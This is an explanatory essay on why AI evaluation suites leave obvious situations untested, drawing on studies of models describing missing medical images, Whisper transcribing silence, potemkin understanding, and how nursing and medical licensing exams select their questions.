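# Obvious Situations That AI Evaluations Leave Untested

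## What it means to skip an obvious situation

An evaluation suite is a set of tests whose results people use to judge an AI system, for example to decide whether a hospital should use it. No suite can include everything, and designers tend to leave out situations where the right response seems too obvious to need checking. A situation left out for this reason is a skipped situation. Skipping these is mostly harmless when people take the test, but an AI system may do well on the whole suite and still fail in a situation that was skipped.

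Tests of medical image reading are a clear case. They ask a system about an X-ray or a photograph, but they do not normally check what happens when the picture is missing. Human candidates would not need this check, since anyone who found a blank space where the X-ray should be would say so. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of late 2025 on 200 questions about images, in 20 categories, with no image attached. One question asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". On average the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the nonexistent image more than 60% of the time. With the kind of extra instructions that evaluators often put in their prompts, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing images in five medical fields, 200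 times each. The model often answered "normal" and sometimes gave no diagnosis, but diseases together outnumbered both, with heart attack and melanoma among the most common.

This was hard to detect from ordinary benchmark scores. On six widely used image and video benchmarks, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy after the researchers removed the pictures. These models are about a year old and newer ones may behave better, but a high score on those benchmarks would not show that they do.

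### Why a finite test needs assumptions

An item is a single question or task in a test, and a trial is one attempt at an item. Both terms appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 53.4% of the articles introducing them offered any evidence of construct validity.

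The items in a test are a sample from a much larger set that the designers could have used, so a pass directly shows only that the system handled the sample. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued decades ago that testing software can reveal bugs but cannot show that none exist. According to the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, he allowed an exception for functions with a finite set of inputs, where a tester can try them all. Nobody can try every input to a system that accepts any sentence or photograph.

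What closes the gap between "passed these items" and "works" is a set of assumptions. Bernot, in *Testing Against Formal Specifications*, gave this a precise form. A test, on this account, has three parts: a set of hypotheses $H$ about the program, a set of tests $T$, and an oracle, meaning some way to decide whether each result is right. The designer wants all three to satisfy

$$H + \text{success}(T) \iff \text{correctness}.$$

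Read from left to right, this means that if the hypotheses hold and the program passes every test, the program is correct. The more a designer assumes, the fewer tests are needed. A designer who assumes that the program is correct runs no tests, while one who assumes very little has to run every possible case, usually an infinite number. Practical testing falls between these extremes, and Bernot observes that the hypotheses are "usually left implicit".

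Bernot's theory applies to programs with a formal specification. A chatbot has none, so nobody can work out its $H$ in the same way, but the trade-off still holds. An unstated assumption is one that nobody has written down but that must be true for a test result to support its conclusion. Bean and Kearns's review gives the example of some mathematics benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, an American competition that forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Anyone who reads a high AIME score as evidence of general mathematical skill is assuming that the skill extends to larger numbers, which language models struggle with. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that exams for people also depend on the candidates not having seen the questions. A model may have seen both the questions and the answers in its training data.

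The US standards agency NIST says that people generalise some AI evaluation results beyond the test setting without justification.

### Three reasons for an omission

Designers leave some items out because they would learn little from the answers. If 999 in 1,000 candidates get an item right, one answer carries on average about 0.01 bits of information, against 1 bit for an item that half of them get right. A driving examiner, for example, does not ask whether the candidate can tell a pedestrian from a poster of one. The International Network's guide applies the same logic to machines, stating that benchmarks are not useful for comparing models if they are too easy or too hard. That advice is sound for ranking models but less sound for finding out whether a system is fit for use. Moreover, the figure of 999 in 1,000 describes people. If nobody has measured the machine on the item, its answer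 could be very informative.

Designers also leave items out because they think something else covers them. Gaudel (2017) notes in lecture slides on software testing that a tester can verify some assumptions by other means, such as static checks on the program, preliminary tests, or prior knowledge of the environment. This is often reasonable, but the safeguard may later disappear. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, sometimes writes fluent sentences over recordings in which nobody speaks. Developers often put a speech detector in front of it or rely on thresholds in its own decoding software, and a tester who knows this might well leave silence out of the suite. But Zolkepli (2026) reports in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that vLLM, a program many companies use to run models, offers no such thresholds. A company that moves Whisper to vLLM loses that protection, and the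 old test results will not show the loss.

Some situations are skipped because nobody thought of them. Bernot remarks, without giving data, that more than half of the factorial programs that people have "proved" correct accept negative numbers and then run forever. The proofs were valid for the inputs they covered, but the people who wrote them had not considered that someone might enter −3.

A field's usual metrics and datasets can lead testers to overlook a situation. Speech researchers often measure invented words with the insertion error rate, but *Calm-Whisper* (2025) explains that this rate can't be calculated for a clip with no spoken words. Most speech datasets consist of segments already cut to the speech, so testers who use them rarely encounter a silent clip and never have to decide whether to include one. Zolkepli searched several datasets for clips on which Whisper invents words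 or repeats them endlessly. Such clips made up 0.41% of GigaSpeech, which holds podcasts and YouTube audio cut to the speech, and 54.70% of AudioSet, which holds uncut YouTube audio. AudioSet is also much noisier, so the cutting may not explain the whole difference, but a tester who used only GigaSpeech would have concluded that the problem was small.

The reason a situation is missing from a suite determines what a reviewer can do. If designers dropped an item as uninformative, or because a filter handles it, the reviewer can ask for the reason and check it. They can test whether this system's pass rate is really high enough to justify dropping the item, or whether the filter is still there. If the situation never occurred to anyone, there is no decision to look up. The suite looks the same in each case because the item is absent. The International Network advises evaluators to state the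 scope of what they measure and to acknowledge excluded aspects, which is worth doing, but they can only acknowledge exclusions they know about.

A reviewable decision can also become invisible when another team reuses a test's questions. AIME's writers knew why they chose easy numbers, but a team that copies the questions into an AI benchmark copies that choice and may never learn the reason. Bean and Kearns's review found that 38.2% of benchmarks took items from human exams and other existing sources, so this kind of reuse is common.

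### Rare, costly and hostile cases

Not every gap in a suite is a skipped situation. Three other sorts of gap look similar and call for different remedies.

Designers leave out rare events because they seldom happen, whether or not the right response is obvious. They skip a situation when they leave it out because the right response is obvious, and such a situation may happen every day. A failed upload of a medical image is a borderline case. It is unusual for any one patient, but if one upload in 10,000 fails, a service that handles a million images a day has 100 failures daily. The correct response, asking for the image again, is also obvious. It makes sense to treat the failed upload as a skipped situation if designers left it out for that reason rather than because it is rare.

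Other tasks are missing because they are too hard or too expensive to test, and the designers know about the gap and regret it. The International Network's guide warns that automatic grading pushes evaluators towards abilities that are easy to score by machine, possibly instead of the ability they care about. Leaving out repeated runs is a borderline case. Asking an easy question once costs almost nothing, but asking 200 easy questions 50 times each takes 10,000 trials. A team that runs each question once may be saving money, or it may be assuming that a system that can do a simple sum will do it every time, and the team may not be sure which.

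Deliberate attacks belong to red-teaming, which the guide describes as adversarial probing to find vulnerabilities. A skipped situation comes up in ordinary use, without an attacker. A question with a false premise can come from either an ordinary user or an attacker. A worried parent may ask how much of an antibiotic to give for a cold, wrongly believing that antibiotics work on colds, and a hostile tester may type the same words to trap the system. An input belongs in the ordinary suite if someone with no wish to cause a failure could plausibly have written it, even if a red team found it first.

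### Five kinds of skipped situation

Skipped situations come in at least five kinds. The list is a working classification and the kinds overlap at the edges.

1. An everyday action with an unstated precondition. Someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and the car has to be there.
2. An easy task, repeated or reworded. A customer asks for the total of the same restaurant bill twice, in slightly different words, and expects the same sum.
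3. A question with no valid answer, because information is missing, a premise is false or the request is illogical. A patient asks what a skin photograph shows after the photograph has failed to upload.
4. Conduct that no professional is expected to show. A lawyer asks for precedents, and the assistant cites a case that no court ever heard.
5. An ordinary event that is missing from the designers' description of the environment. A caller stops talking for ten seconds while the transcription software keeps running.

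People handle all these kinds of situations without effort, or at least other people expect them to, which is a reason to look for gaps there. Bean, Hafner and colleagues argue in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that designers have to choose which sorts of generalisation to test and which to assume, and recommend testing where humans are mostly robust and models often are not. For example, rewording a question by swapping an unimportant detail may affect a model while hardly affecting a person. Bean and Kearns add in their review that exams for people are unlikely to repeat one question in several phrasings, so a benchmark that copies an exam will not have the repetitions either.

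The silent caller shows how a situation can be too ordinary to notice. When nobody speaks, the correct transcript is empty. Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone and got words on 61.9% of them. On 1,168 clips of other non-speech sound, the model produced words on 89.9%. The room-tone sample is small, and rates vary a good deal with the recordings and with what counts as output. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment that found text on 40.3% of non-speech inputs. Even that rate is far too high for a product that people use to take notes. A suite that tests silence also needs to test speech, because silence alone would favour a model that often misses speech. A Malay version of Whisper, whose training included non-speech audio, produced words on only 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but it also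 recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, against 69.8% for large-v3.

Whether a situation counts as skipped depends on the evaluation suite and the date. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) collects tasks that people solve easily and current models still find difficult, including problems with numbers, spatial reasoning and following instructions. Anyone who runs that benchmark is no longer skipping those tasks. However, *Blind-Spots-Bench* acknowledges that developers can train models on a public benchmark. If they do, a pass on the published items is little evidence of how a model handles similar, unpublished situations.

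### Why the list has no natural end

Test designers cannot find every skipped situation by listing everything the test takes for granted and checking each entry, because they could never finish the list. The frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, explains why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with the rules that painting an object changes its colour and moving an object changes its position. Suppose a program has only these two rules, paints a red object blue and then moves it into the garden. It cannot deduce that the object is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object also changes its colour.

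The programmer can add a rule for each property that an action doesn't change, but with $M$ actions and $N$ properties this takes nearly $M \times N$ rules. A world with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need almost 100,000 rules, nearly all of them obvious. Logicians later found compact ways to say that things stay as they are unless there is evidence otherwise, and this narrow version of the problem is more or less solved.

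The wider version of the frame problem has not been solved. Suppose a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. How could the robot know that it has considered everything that matters? It could consider only relevant facts, but relevance depends on the task. The cup matters for making tea, and the shelf under it matters for cleaning the cupboard. A rule for recognising the task needs its own account of what is relevant, and so on, which some philosophers see as an infinite regress. Others reply that people also miss consequences and manage well enough.

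*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) connects the car wash question to this problem, since the question never mentions where the car is. The link to today's language models is loose, because the philosophical debate mostly concerned programs that store their knowledge as explicit sentences, which language models do not do. But a tester who lists assumptions does write explicit sentences about an open-ended world, such as that the car is at home, the photograph arrived, somebody is speaking, or the cited case exists. Each new context makes more sentences relevant. The encyclopedia notes that classical AI succeeded in narrow domains such as chess, where the designers knew in advance every fact that could matter. Similarly, a tester has a better chance of writing a nearly complete list for software that reads one type of form than for a general assistant. Engineers in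 autonomous driving try to describe the whole environment, and they have to ask both how much of the description their tests include (coverage) and whether the description leaves anything out (completeness).

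## When a test made for people is valid for a machine

Teachers can use a handful of questions to find out whether a student understands a concept. This works because people tend to misunderstand a concept in a small number of ways, which good questions can rule out. AI developers often give the same questions to language models, whose misunderstandings may differ from people's. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) sets out what must be true for such a test to work on a machine.

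In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) had already made a less formal version of the argument about the American bar exam. A good score counts in a human candidate's favour because we assume people can apply the tested skills to other legal work. That assumption is somewhat doubtful even for people, and they saw no basis for extending it to language models. The exam also puts too much weight on subject knowledge, which language models are good at.

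### Keystone sets

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as poems and attempted definitions for the haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. The set $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains every interpretation a person could have, and $\mathcal{F}_l$ contains every interpretation a language model could have.

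A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they understand the concept. In symbols,

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

"Minimal" means that the guarantee fails if the tester drops even one question from $S$. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in $S$ correctly but its interpretation is not $f^*$. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

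A haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose everyone either knows this or believes the pattern is 5-8-5. People with the wrong belief will predictably reject every real haiku and accept every 5-8-5 poem. A single poem of either pattern is therefore a keystone set.

| Who is judging | Is a 5-7-5 poem a haiku? | Is a 5-8-5 poem a haiku? | Is a 6-6-5 poem a haiku? |
|---|---|---|---|
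| Person who knows the rule | Yes | No | No |
| Person who believes in 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No |
| Model that only checks for 17 syllables in total | Yes | No | Yes |

The model passes whichever keystone set the tester picks, but it wrongly classifies the 6-6-5 poem as a haiku. The tester had no reason to include that poem, because both kinds of people get it right. More generally, if every interpretation in $\mathcal{F}_h$ gives the right answer to a question, then removing the question does not let any mistaken person pass, so a minimal set never contains it. A skipped situation is a question that the designers believe every person would get right.

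### What validity requires

Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystone sets are valid for language models if $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$, but the argument only needs $\mathcal{F}_l \subseteq \mathcal{F}_h$, meaning that every misunderstanding a model could have is also one that a person could have. Under this weaker condition, any model interpretation $f$ that gets all of $S$ right is also in $\mathcal{F}_h$, so $f = f^*$ by the definition of a keystone set. Models do not have to be capable of every human mistake, so a haiku test is still valid for a model that would never think the syllable pattern is 5-8-5.

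A particular test may be valid under an even weaker condition. It is valid exactly when no wrong interpretation in $\mathcal{F}_l$ gets every question in $S$ right. For example, a model that called every haiku a non-haiku and every non-haiku a haiku would be unlike any person, but the first question would expose it. Nobody can list $\mathcal{F}_l$, however, so researchers either look for potemkins directly or check whether models' mistakes resemble people's.

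Exam scores are still meaningful. A model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should get about 95% of another random sample from the same pool. Problems arise when someone uses the score to predict performance on other kinds of work.

The framework also assumes that an interpretation gives one fixed answer for each string. But people and models sometimes make mistakes about concepts they understand, as when a poet miscounts the syllables in a haiku once. Experiments can only count wrong answers, and some of those will be slips of this kind.

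### Correct definitions, wrong applications

In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After each correct definition, the researchers asked the model to classify examples of the concept, generate a new example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

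The average "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing, but the classification figure is on a different scale. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate so that guessing would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5% of the answers were wrong. The other two figures are ordinary error rates. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the doubling but halves all three columns, which wrongly turns 40% into 20% for generating and editing. A conference copy of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, although the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.

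GPT-4o correctly explained that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. But when asked for a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it gave a wrong answer, though any number between 5 and 9 would have been correct.

Other tasks were harder than "use the concept" suggests. One game theory prompt asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (those where nobody can gain without someone else losing), and sometimes also required that no number appear twice. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed to generate a valid example for any of the game theory concepts they had defined. A student who understands Pareto optimality could also get that table wrong. On psychological biases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors in generating or editing but got 31% of the classifications wrong. Three psychologists set the correct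 classifications by majority vote on posts from a Reddit forum, and some of them are probably debatable.

A correct definition alone is also weak evidence that a model understands a concept, as the researchers acknowledge. To simulate a larger test, they also required correct answers to some classification questions, then checked whether the model could answer ten more. According to the conference copy, the share of concepts that passed rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four added questions. The researchers call the gain modest, but getting all ten right is a strict standard. If errors were independent, a model that answered 91% of these questions correctly would pass only about 40% of the time.

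### Models that grade themselves

Hand-made tests cover few concepts, so the same researchers built an automated procedure. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. If the answer is right, the model writes five related questions and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. It then grades both versions without being told which is which. Every verdict other than the expected one counts as a potemkin.

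The average rate over nine models was 0.62. This figure is again doubled, so the verdict was unexpected about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound. If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grading was wrong, and both point to a misunderstanding. The procedure misses the error when the model accepts a wrong answer.

The bound is less reliable than this suggests because it treats every disagreement as a misunderstanding. Some disagreements may be slips, or may come from an ambiguous question that the model wrote itself. A model asked to add a subtle error may also fail to add one, and the test then marks it wrong for accepting the unchanged answer.

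In a simpler check, models produced examples or non-examples of the 32 concepts and then, in a separate query, classified what they had produced. They contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, with GPT-4o at 32% and the reasoning model o3-mini at 1.5%. In the automated procedure, however, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, with a rate of 0.66 against 0.46. The LessWrong post notes this pattern for reasoning models but offers no explanation. Apparently a model can be consistent with its own examples and still use a concept incorrectly.

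### Later evidence of the same gap

All these models are far behind the best of late 2026, so the rates are out of date. Later studies used different tests and cannot show how a current model would do on the original 32 concepts, but they show that the gap between stating a concept and applying it persisted in later models.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports the largest gap. A Llama model was right 99.4% of the time when asked what a character in a story knew or believed, but only 27.5% of the time when a question required it to apply that knowledge. The gap varied considerably with the model and the task. Adding help to the prompt closed part of it, as did further training. At least some of these models had a usable ability that the standard prompt did not bring out.

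In *CORE* (2025), researchers asked a model to describe the concept involved after it got a mathematics exercise wrong, and in most cases it recited the definition and properties correctly. They asked only after failures, so the result does not show how often a model can recite a concept but fail to apply it.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026) tested reasoning models on puzzles where the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to ten new cases. Models often applied a rule to some cases and not to others. The share of puzzles on which they got at least a given number of cases right fell steadily as that number rose, whereas a model that either had the rule or lacked it would mostly score ten or zero.

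Even the definitions may be weaker evidence than they look. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models notice falsified definitions and found 69 that every model accepted. The original of one described systems in which "the interaction between the user and the system" resembles a human dialogue. The false version dropped "between the user and the system", and many people would probably accept it too. In 78 other cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. Sometimes the reasoning model had silently filled in the missing part.

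### Whether a definition is a keystone for people

The main experiment's weakest premise is that a correct definition proves understanding in people. The LessWrong post calls this obviously wrong, since students memorise definitions to pass exams. Psychology offers some support for that objection. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) cites experiments in which many people who knew what an even number is still said that 798 is "less even" than 400. It also cites evidence that people who apply an if-then rule correctly in one setting often fail to apply it in another.

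If people can define a concept correctly without understanding it, the experiment does not show that models fail in ways no human would. Showing this would require a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same items under stated conditions, which Mancoridis and colleagues did not collect. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes. Such judgements can overestimate people. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models lag behind people in understanding simple statements, and argues that the original comparison overestimated the people and underestimated the models.

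The LessWrong author nevertheless guesses that people who can define a concept would not fail to use it as often as 20% to 30% of the time. This seems right for identifying a slant rhyme but less clear for constructing payoff tables. Even if the guess is wrong, those models often could not use concepts they could define, so a correct definition was poor evidence of their ability to use the concept.

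### Whether stronger models err as people do

There is some evidence that models' misunderstandings become more human as models improve, which would make tests made for people more valid for them. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave 38 models 383 logic problems designed to trigger fallacies that a theory of human reasoning predicts. In one human experiment behind the theory, people were told that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. When also told that Sally has a king, 60% concluded that Mary has an ace, which does not follow.

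Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers, had a larger share of their errors match the predicted fallacies. The correlation was moderate (0.36). The higher-rated models were no more accurate on these problems. The researchers had chosen problems that people tend to get wrong, so the result provides little evidence about mistakes that people never make.

Multiple-choice tests show a smaller shift. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025), when the smallest model chose a wrong option, it picked the students' most common mistake 51.6% of the time. The largest model, with about 144 times as many parameters, did so 59.3% of the time. Picking a wrong option at random would match the students' most common mistake a third of the time. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a closer match. Over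 160 items, the correlation between the share of models and the share of people who answered each item correctly was 0.67. On items that at least three quarters of the models failed, only 48.7% of people answered correctly.

Other results are less encouraging:

- *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used word puzzles with data from 10,000 human solvers each. The correlation between human difficulty and model misses stayed between 0.28 and 0.30 across four sizes of Qwen model, though it was about 0.42 for two commercial models.
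- *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models agreed with each other about which questions are difficult more than they agreed with students, and that larger models were no better at predicting what students find hard.
- In *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compared vision-language models with children, larger models answered more like abler participants in mathematics and sentence understanding, but there was no such general trend in vocabulary or matrix puzzles.

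*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used unusually good human data, with error rates from hundreds of thousands of candidates on 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam. Extra reasoning made weak models' errors correlate more closely with human difficulty. The strongest models' errors correlated with it only weakly, partly because these models made few errors of any kind (Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%). Extra reasoning also caused some errors on easier questions. Of 204 such questions, there were 11 that Qwen3-VL-32B usually got right without extra reasoning and wrong with it.

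These studies cannot settle whether tests made for people are valid for models. A valid test must reveal every misunderstanding that a model has and people don't, but a test could miss many of these with a correlation of 0.67, or even 0.9. The data also come from questions that some people get wrong. When everyone answers a question correctly, there are no human errors to compare with a model's, and most of the situations that evaluations skip are ones that everyone gets right.

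### Why such gaps are easy to miss

Models may lack some of the obvious facts that test designers skip, because people seldom write such facts down. The computer scientists Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this tendency reporting bias. For example, someone describing a trip to a car wash does not mention bringing the car. The text used to train a model may therefore contain few direct statements of facts that everybody knows. A model may still infer them from the rest of that text, but assuming that it has done so is a poor reason to leave a question out of a test.

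People are also bad at guessing where a model will fail. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, but when people did generalise, they were sometimes badly wrong. For example, those who saw a correct answer to a problem about income and saving became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 (70B) solved the saving problem and got the arithmetic wrong.

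This can make a more capable model worse in use. In an example from the same paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not easier single-variable calculus. A user who tries both models may give the first only arithmetic and trust the second with all mathematics. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the first model answers all the questions it is given correctly, while the second gets a third of its questions wrong.

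Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models, using a small language model trained on the survey answers to simulate people's beliefs. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched those beliefs best when users needed only 50% confidence to rely on a model, and worst when they needed 99%. The scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so the ranking there is weak evidence. A test designer who has watched a model pass hard questions could easily make the same inference as the survey respondents and leave the easy ones out, although none of the respondents were designing a test.

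## How licensing exams decide what not to ask

A professional licence gives someone the legal right to do a job and is meant to protect the public from people who are not competent to do it. Most licences require an exam, and the organisations that run these exams often publish how they choose the questions, so readers can see where the obvious ones are removed. The NCLEX, which nurses in the United States must pass before they can practise, is a well-documented example. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) runs it and describes the current procedure in its *2026 NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026).

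### From the job to the questions

Every three years, NCSBN carries out a practice analysis, a survey of new nurses about the work they do. It uses the results and the legal limits on what nurses may do to write a test plan that sets the share of questions for each topic. The plan for registered nurses that took effect in April 2026 gives 13% to 19% of the questions to drugs and injected therapies, 10% to 16% to safety and infection control, and 6% to 12% to basic care and comfort. Nursing instructors write the questions, and a panel of practising nurses then checks that each one is accurate and reflects entry-level work.

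NCSBN (2011) explained that it links every exam item to a job task from the practice analysis. This keeps out irrelevant questions, but it also means that nobody will write a question about an ability unless it appears on a list of nursing tasks. Such a list will include giving an injection but probably not noticing that the patient's bed is empty, since nobody thinks of that as a nursing skill.

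The designers also try to remove difficulties unrelated to nursing. For example, they keep the reading level low so that the exam does not become a reading test. When a question does not give a patient's age, candidates should generally assume that the patient is an adult. It makes sense to write that rule down because a candidate could reasonably wonder about the age, but there is no similar reason to write down things that no candidate would wonder about.

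NCSBN then pretests new items by including them, unscored, in the exams of a large sample of real candidates. It uses the answers to work out how difficult each item is, and items that meet its statistical standards can count in later exams. Because difficulty is measured on nursing candidates, it may be quite different for a language model.

The passing standard also depends on knowing who takes the exam. NCSBN's board of directors reviews the standard every three years and aims to set it at the minimum ability needed for safe entry-level nursing. The board considers the judgements of an expert panel, past results, a survey of educators and employers, and how well prepared high school graduates interested in nursing are. It therefore knows roughly who will sit the exam, and can set a pass mark that works for those people without asking whether it would work for anyone else.

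### Why easy questions disappear

The NCLEX is a computerised adaptive test. After each answer, the computer re-estimates the candidate's ability and selects an item that fits the test plan and that the candidate has about a 50% chance of getting right. The exam has between 85 and 150 items, and after the minimum it stops as soon as it is 95% certain that the candidate is above or below the passing standard. NCSBN says it uses this format for efficiency. On a paper exam, able candidates have to answer all the easy items, which reveals very little about how able they are.

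The mathematics behind this is short. NCSBN's 2011 article says that it checks candidates' answers against the Rasch model, in which the chance $P$ of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the candidate's ability $\theta$ and the item's difficulty $b$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

Item information is how much an answer to an item narrows the estimate of the test-taker's ability. In general it equals the square of the slope of this curve divided by the variance of the answer. In the Rasch model the slope and the variance are both $P(1 - P)$, so the formula reduces to

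$$I = P(1 - P).$$

Information adds up over items, so we can easily compare a few hard questions with many easy ones. The last column below gives about how many items it takes to provide as much information as an 85-item exam on which the candidate has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly.

| Chance of a correct answer | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 85 |
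| 0.70 | 0.21 | 101 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 447 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 2,146 |

An item that a candidate has a 99% chance of getting right gives about 1/25 as much information as one with a 50% chance. An exam made up of the easier items would need more than 2,000 questions to be as precise as the 85-item one, and no exam body would give one that long.

Suppose a machine is right only 70% of the time on one of these items that nearly everyone answers correctly. The item carries 0.21 units of information for the machine, about 21 times as much as for people. The designers dropped the item years ago for a reason that doesn't apply to the machine.

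This calculation has to treat machines as a separate population. Under the Rasch model, two test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of answering any given item correctly, so if a borderline nurse has a 99% chance on some item, a machine with the same ability score should too. If the machine's chance is only 70%, it does not fit the model, and adjusting its ability score to correct this would worsen the fit on other items. The item is in effect harder for the machine, by about 3.7 units on the scale that measures $\theta$ and $b$.

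NCSBN, the nursing exam body, checks its items for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability in different groups have different chances of getting an item right. Experts review the flagged items and remove those whose difficulty comes from something irrelevant to nursing. An AI evaluator could run the same check with AI models as one group and people as the other, but would want to keep many of the flagged items because they show where the models differ from people. The check only works on items that somebody has written, so it would not find obvious situations that the test leaves out.

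Some tests also keep mastery items, which reveal little about ability because nearly everyone passes them, but which stay in because a failure would be dangerous. In the British driving test, for instance, a candidate who commits a single dangerous fault fails, however well they drove otherwise. The NCLEX test plan guarantees that every candidate gets questions about safety, but all the exam's pass rules use the overall ability estimate, so no single wrong answer fails anyone. For an AI system that will work in a hospital, it seems reasonable to copy the driving test and fail any system that describes an X-ray it never received.

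### The end of a clinical skills exam

Step 2 Clinical Skills (Step 2 CS), a part of the US national medical licensing exam introduced in 2004, was discontinued after most candidates had been passing it for years. Candidates spent a day taking histories from laypeople trained to play patients, examining them, and suggesting diagnoses. In 2019, 95% of candidates from US and Canadian MD-granting schools passed on their first attempt, AAMCNews reported in *What the elimination of a major medical licensing exam*.

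Critics complained that the encounters felt artificial and that the exam cost too much for what it revealed. The fee had reached $1,300, and many students also paid for flights and hotels because the country had only six test sites. At a 95% pass rate, students paid about $26,000 in fees for each first-time failure. Keeping one incompetent doctor out of practice would have cost even more, because students who failed could retake the exam.

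The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) and the Federation of State Medical Boards, which jointly sponsored the USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills exam, suspended it in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They considered an online version but rejected it, partly because nobody can perform a physical examination through a screen and partly because it would not have been much cheaper. NBME's *Work to Relaunch USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Discontinued* (2021) dates the end of the exam to 26 January 2021. The sponsors said that no single factor had decided the matter, so the pass rate alone does not explain the decision.

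The exam may have been useful despite its high pass rate. Toshi Uchida, who directed a clinical education centre at Northwestern University, told AAMCNews that the exam had pushed medical schools to pay more attention to clinical skills. If that is right, students passed partly because the exam existed, and a pass rate from 2019 is a poor guide to what they can do without it. Another medical educator, Rachel Yudkowsky, warned that schools are sometimes reluctant to fail their own students.

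Graduates of foreign medical schools, who make up nearly a quarter of doctors in US residency and fellowship training, had relied on Step 2 CS to prove that they could work in the American system. The body that certifies them quickly created other routes, which required passing an English and patient communication test designed for doctors. For American students, many of the same skills became the responsibility of their schools and state boards. The difference seems sensible because regulators know what accredited American schools teach, but know less about schools elsewhere and so want separate evidence. A language model has no medical schooling, so by this reasoning regulators should require more evidence for it than for either group.

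### The birth certificate

Licensing exams can leave out a lot, such as whether a future lawyer would make up a precedent, because they are only one of several checks. NCSBN defends its exam using the psychometrician Michael Kane's method, a chain of inferences from the score to fitness for work, but candidates must complete an approved nursing programme before they can take it. New doctors practise under supervision for years. Many nursing boards check applicants' criminal records, and American bar authorities investigate future lawyers' character. If a licensed professional later behaves badly, a board can suspend or remove the licence.

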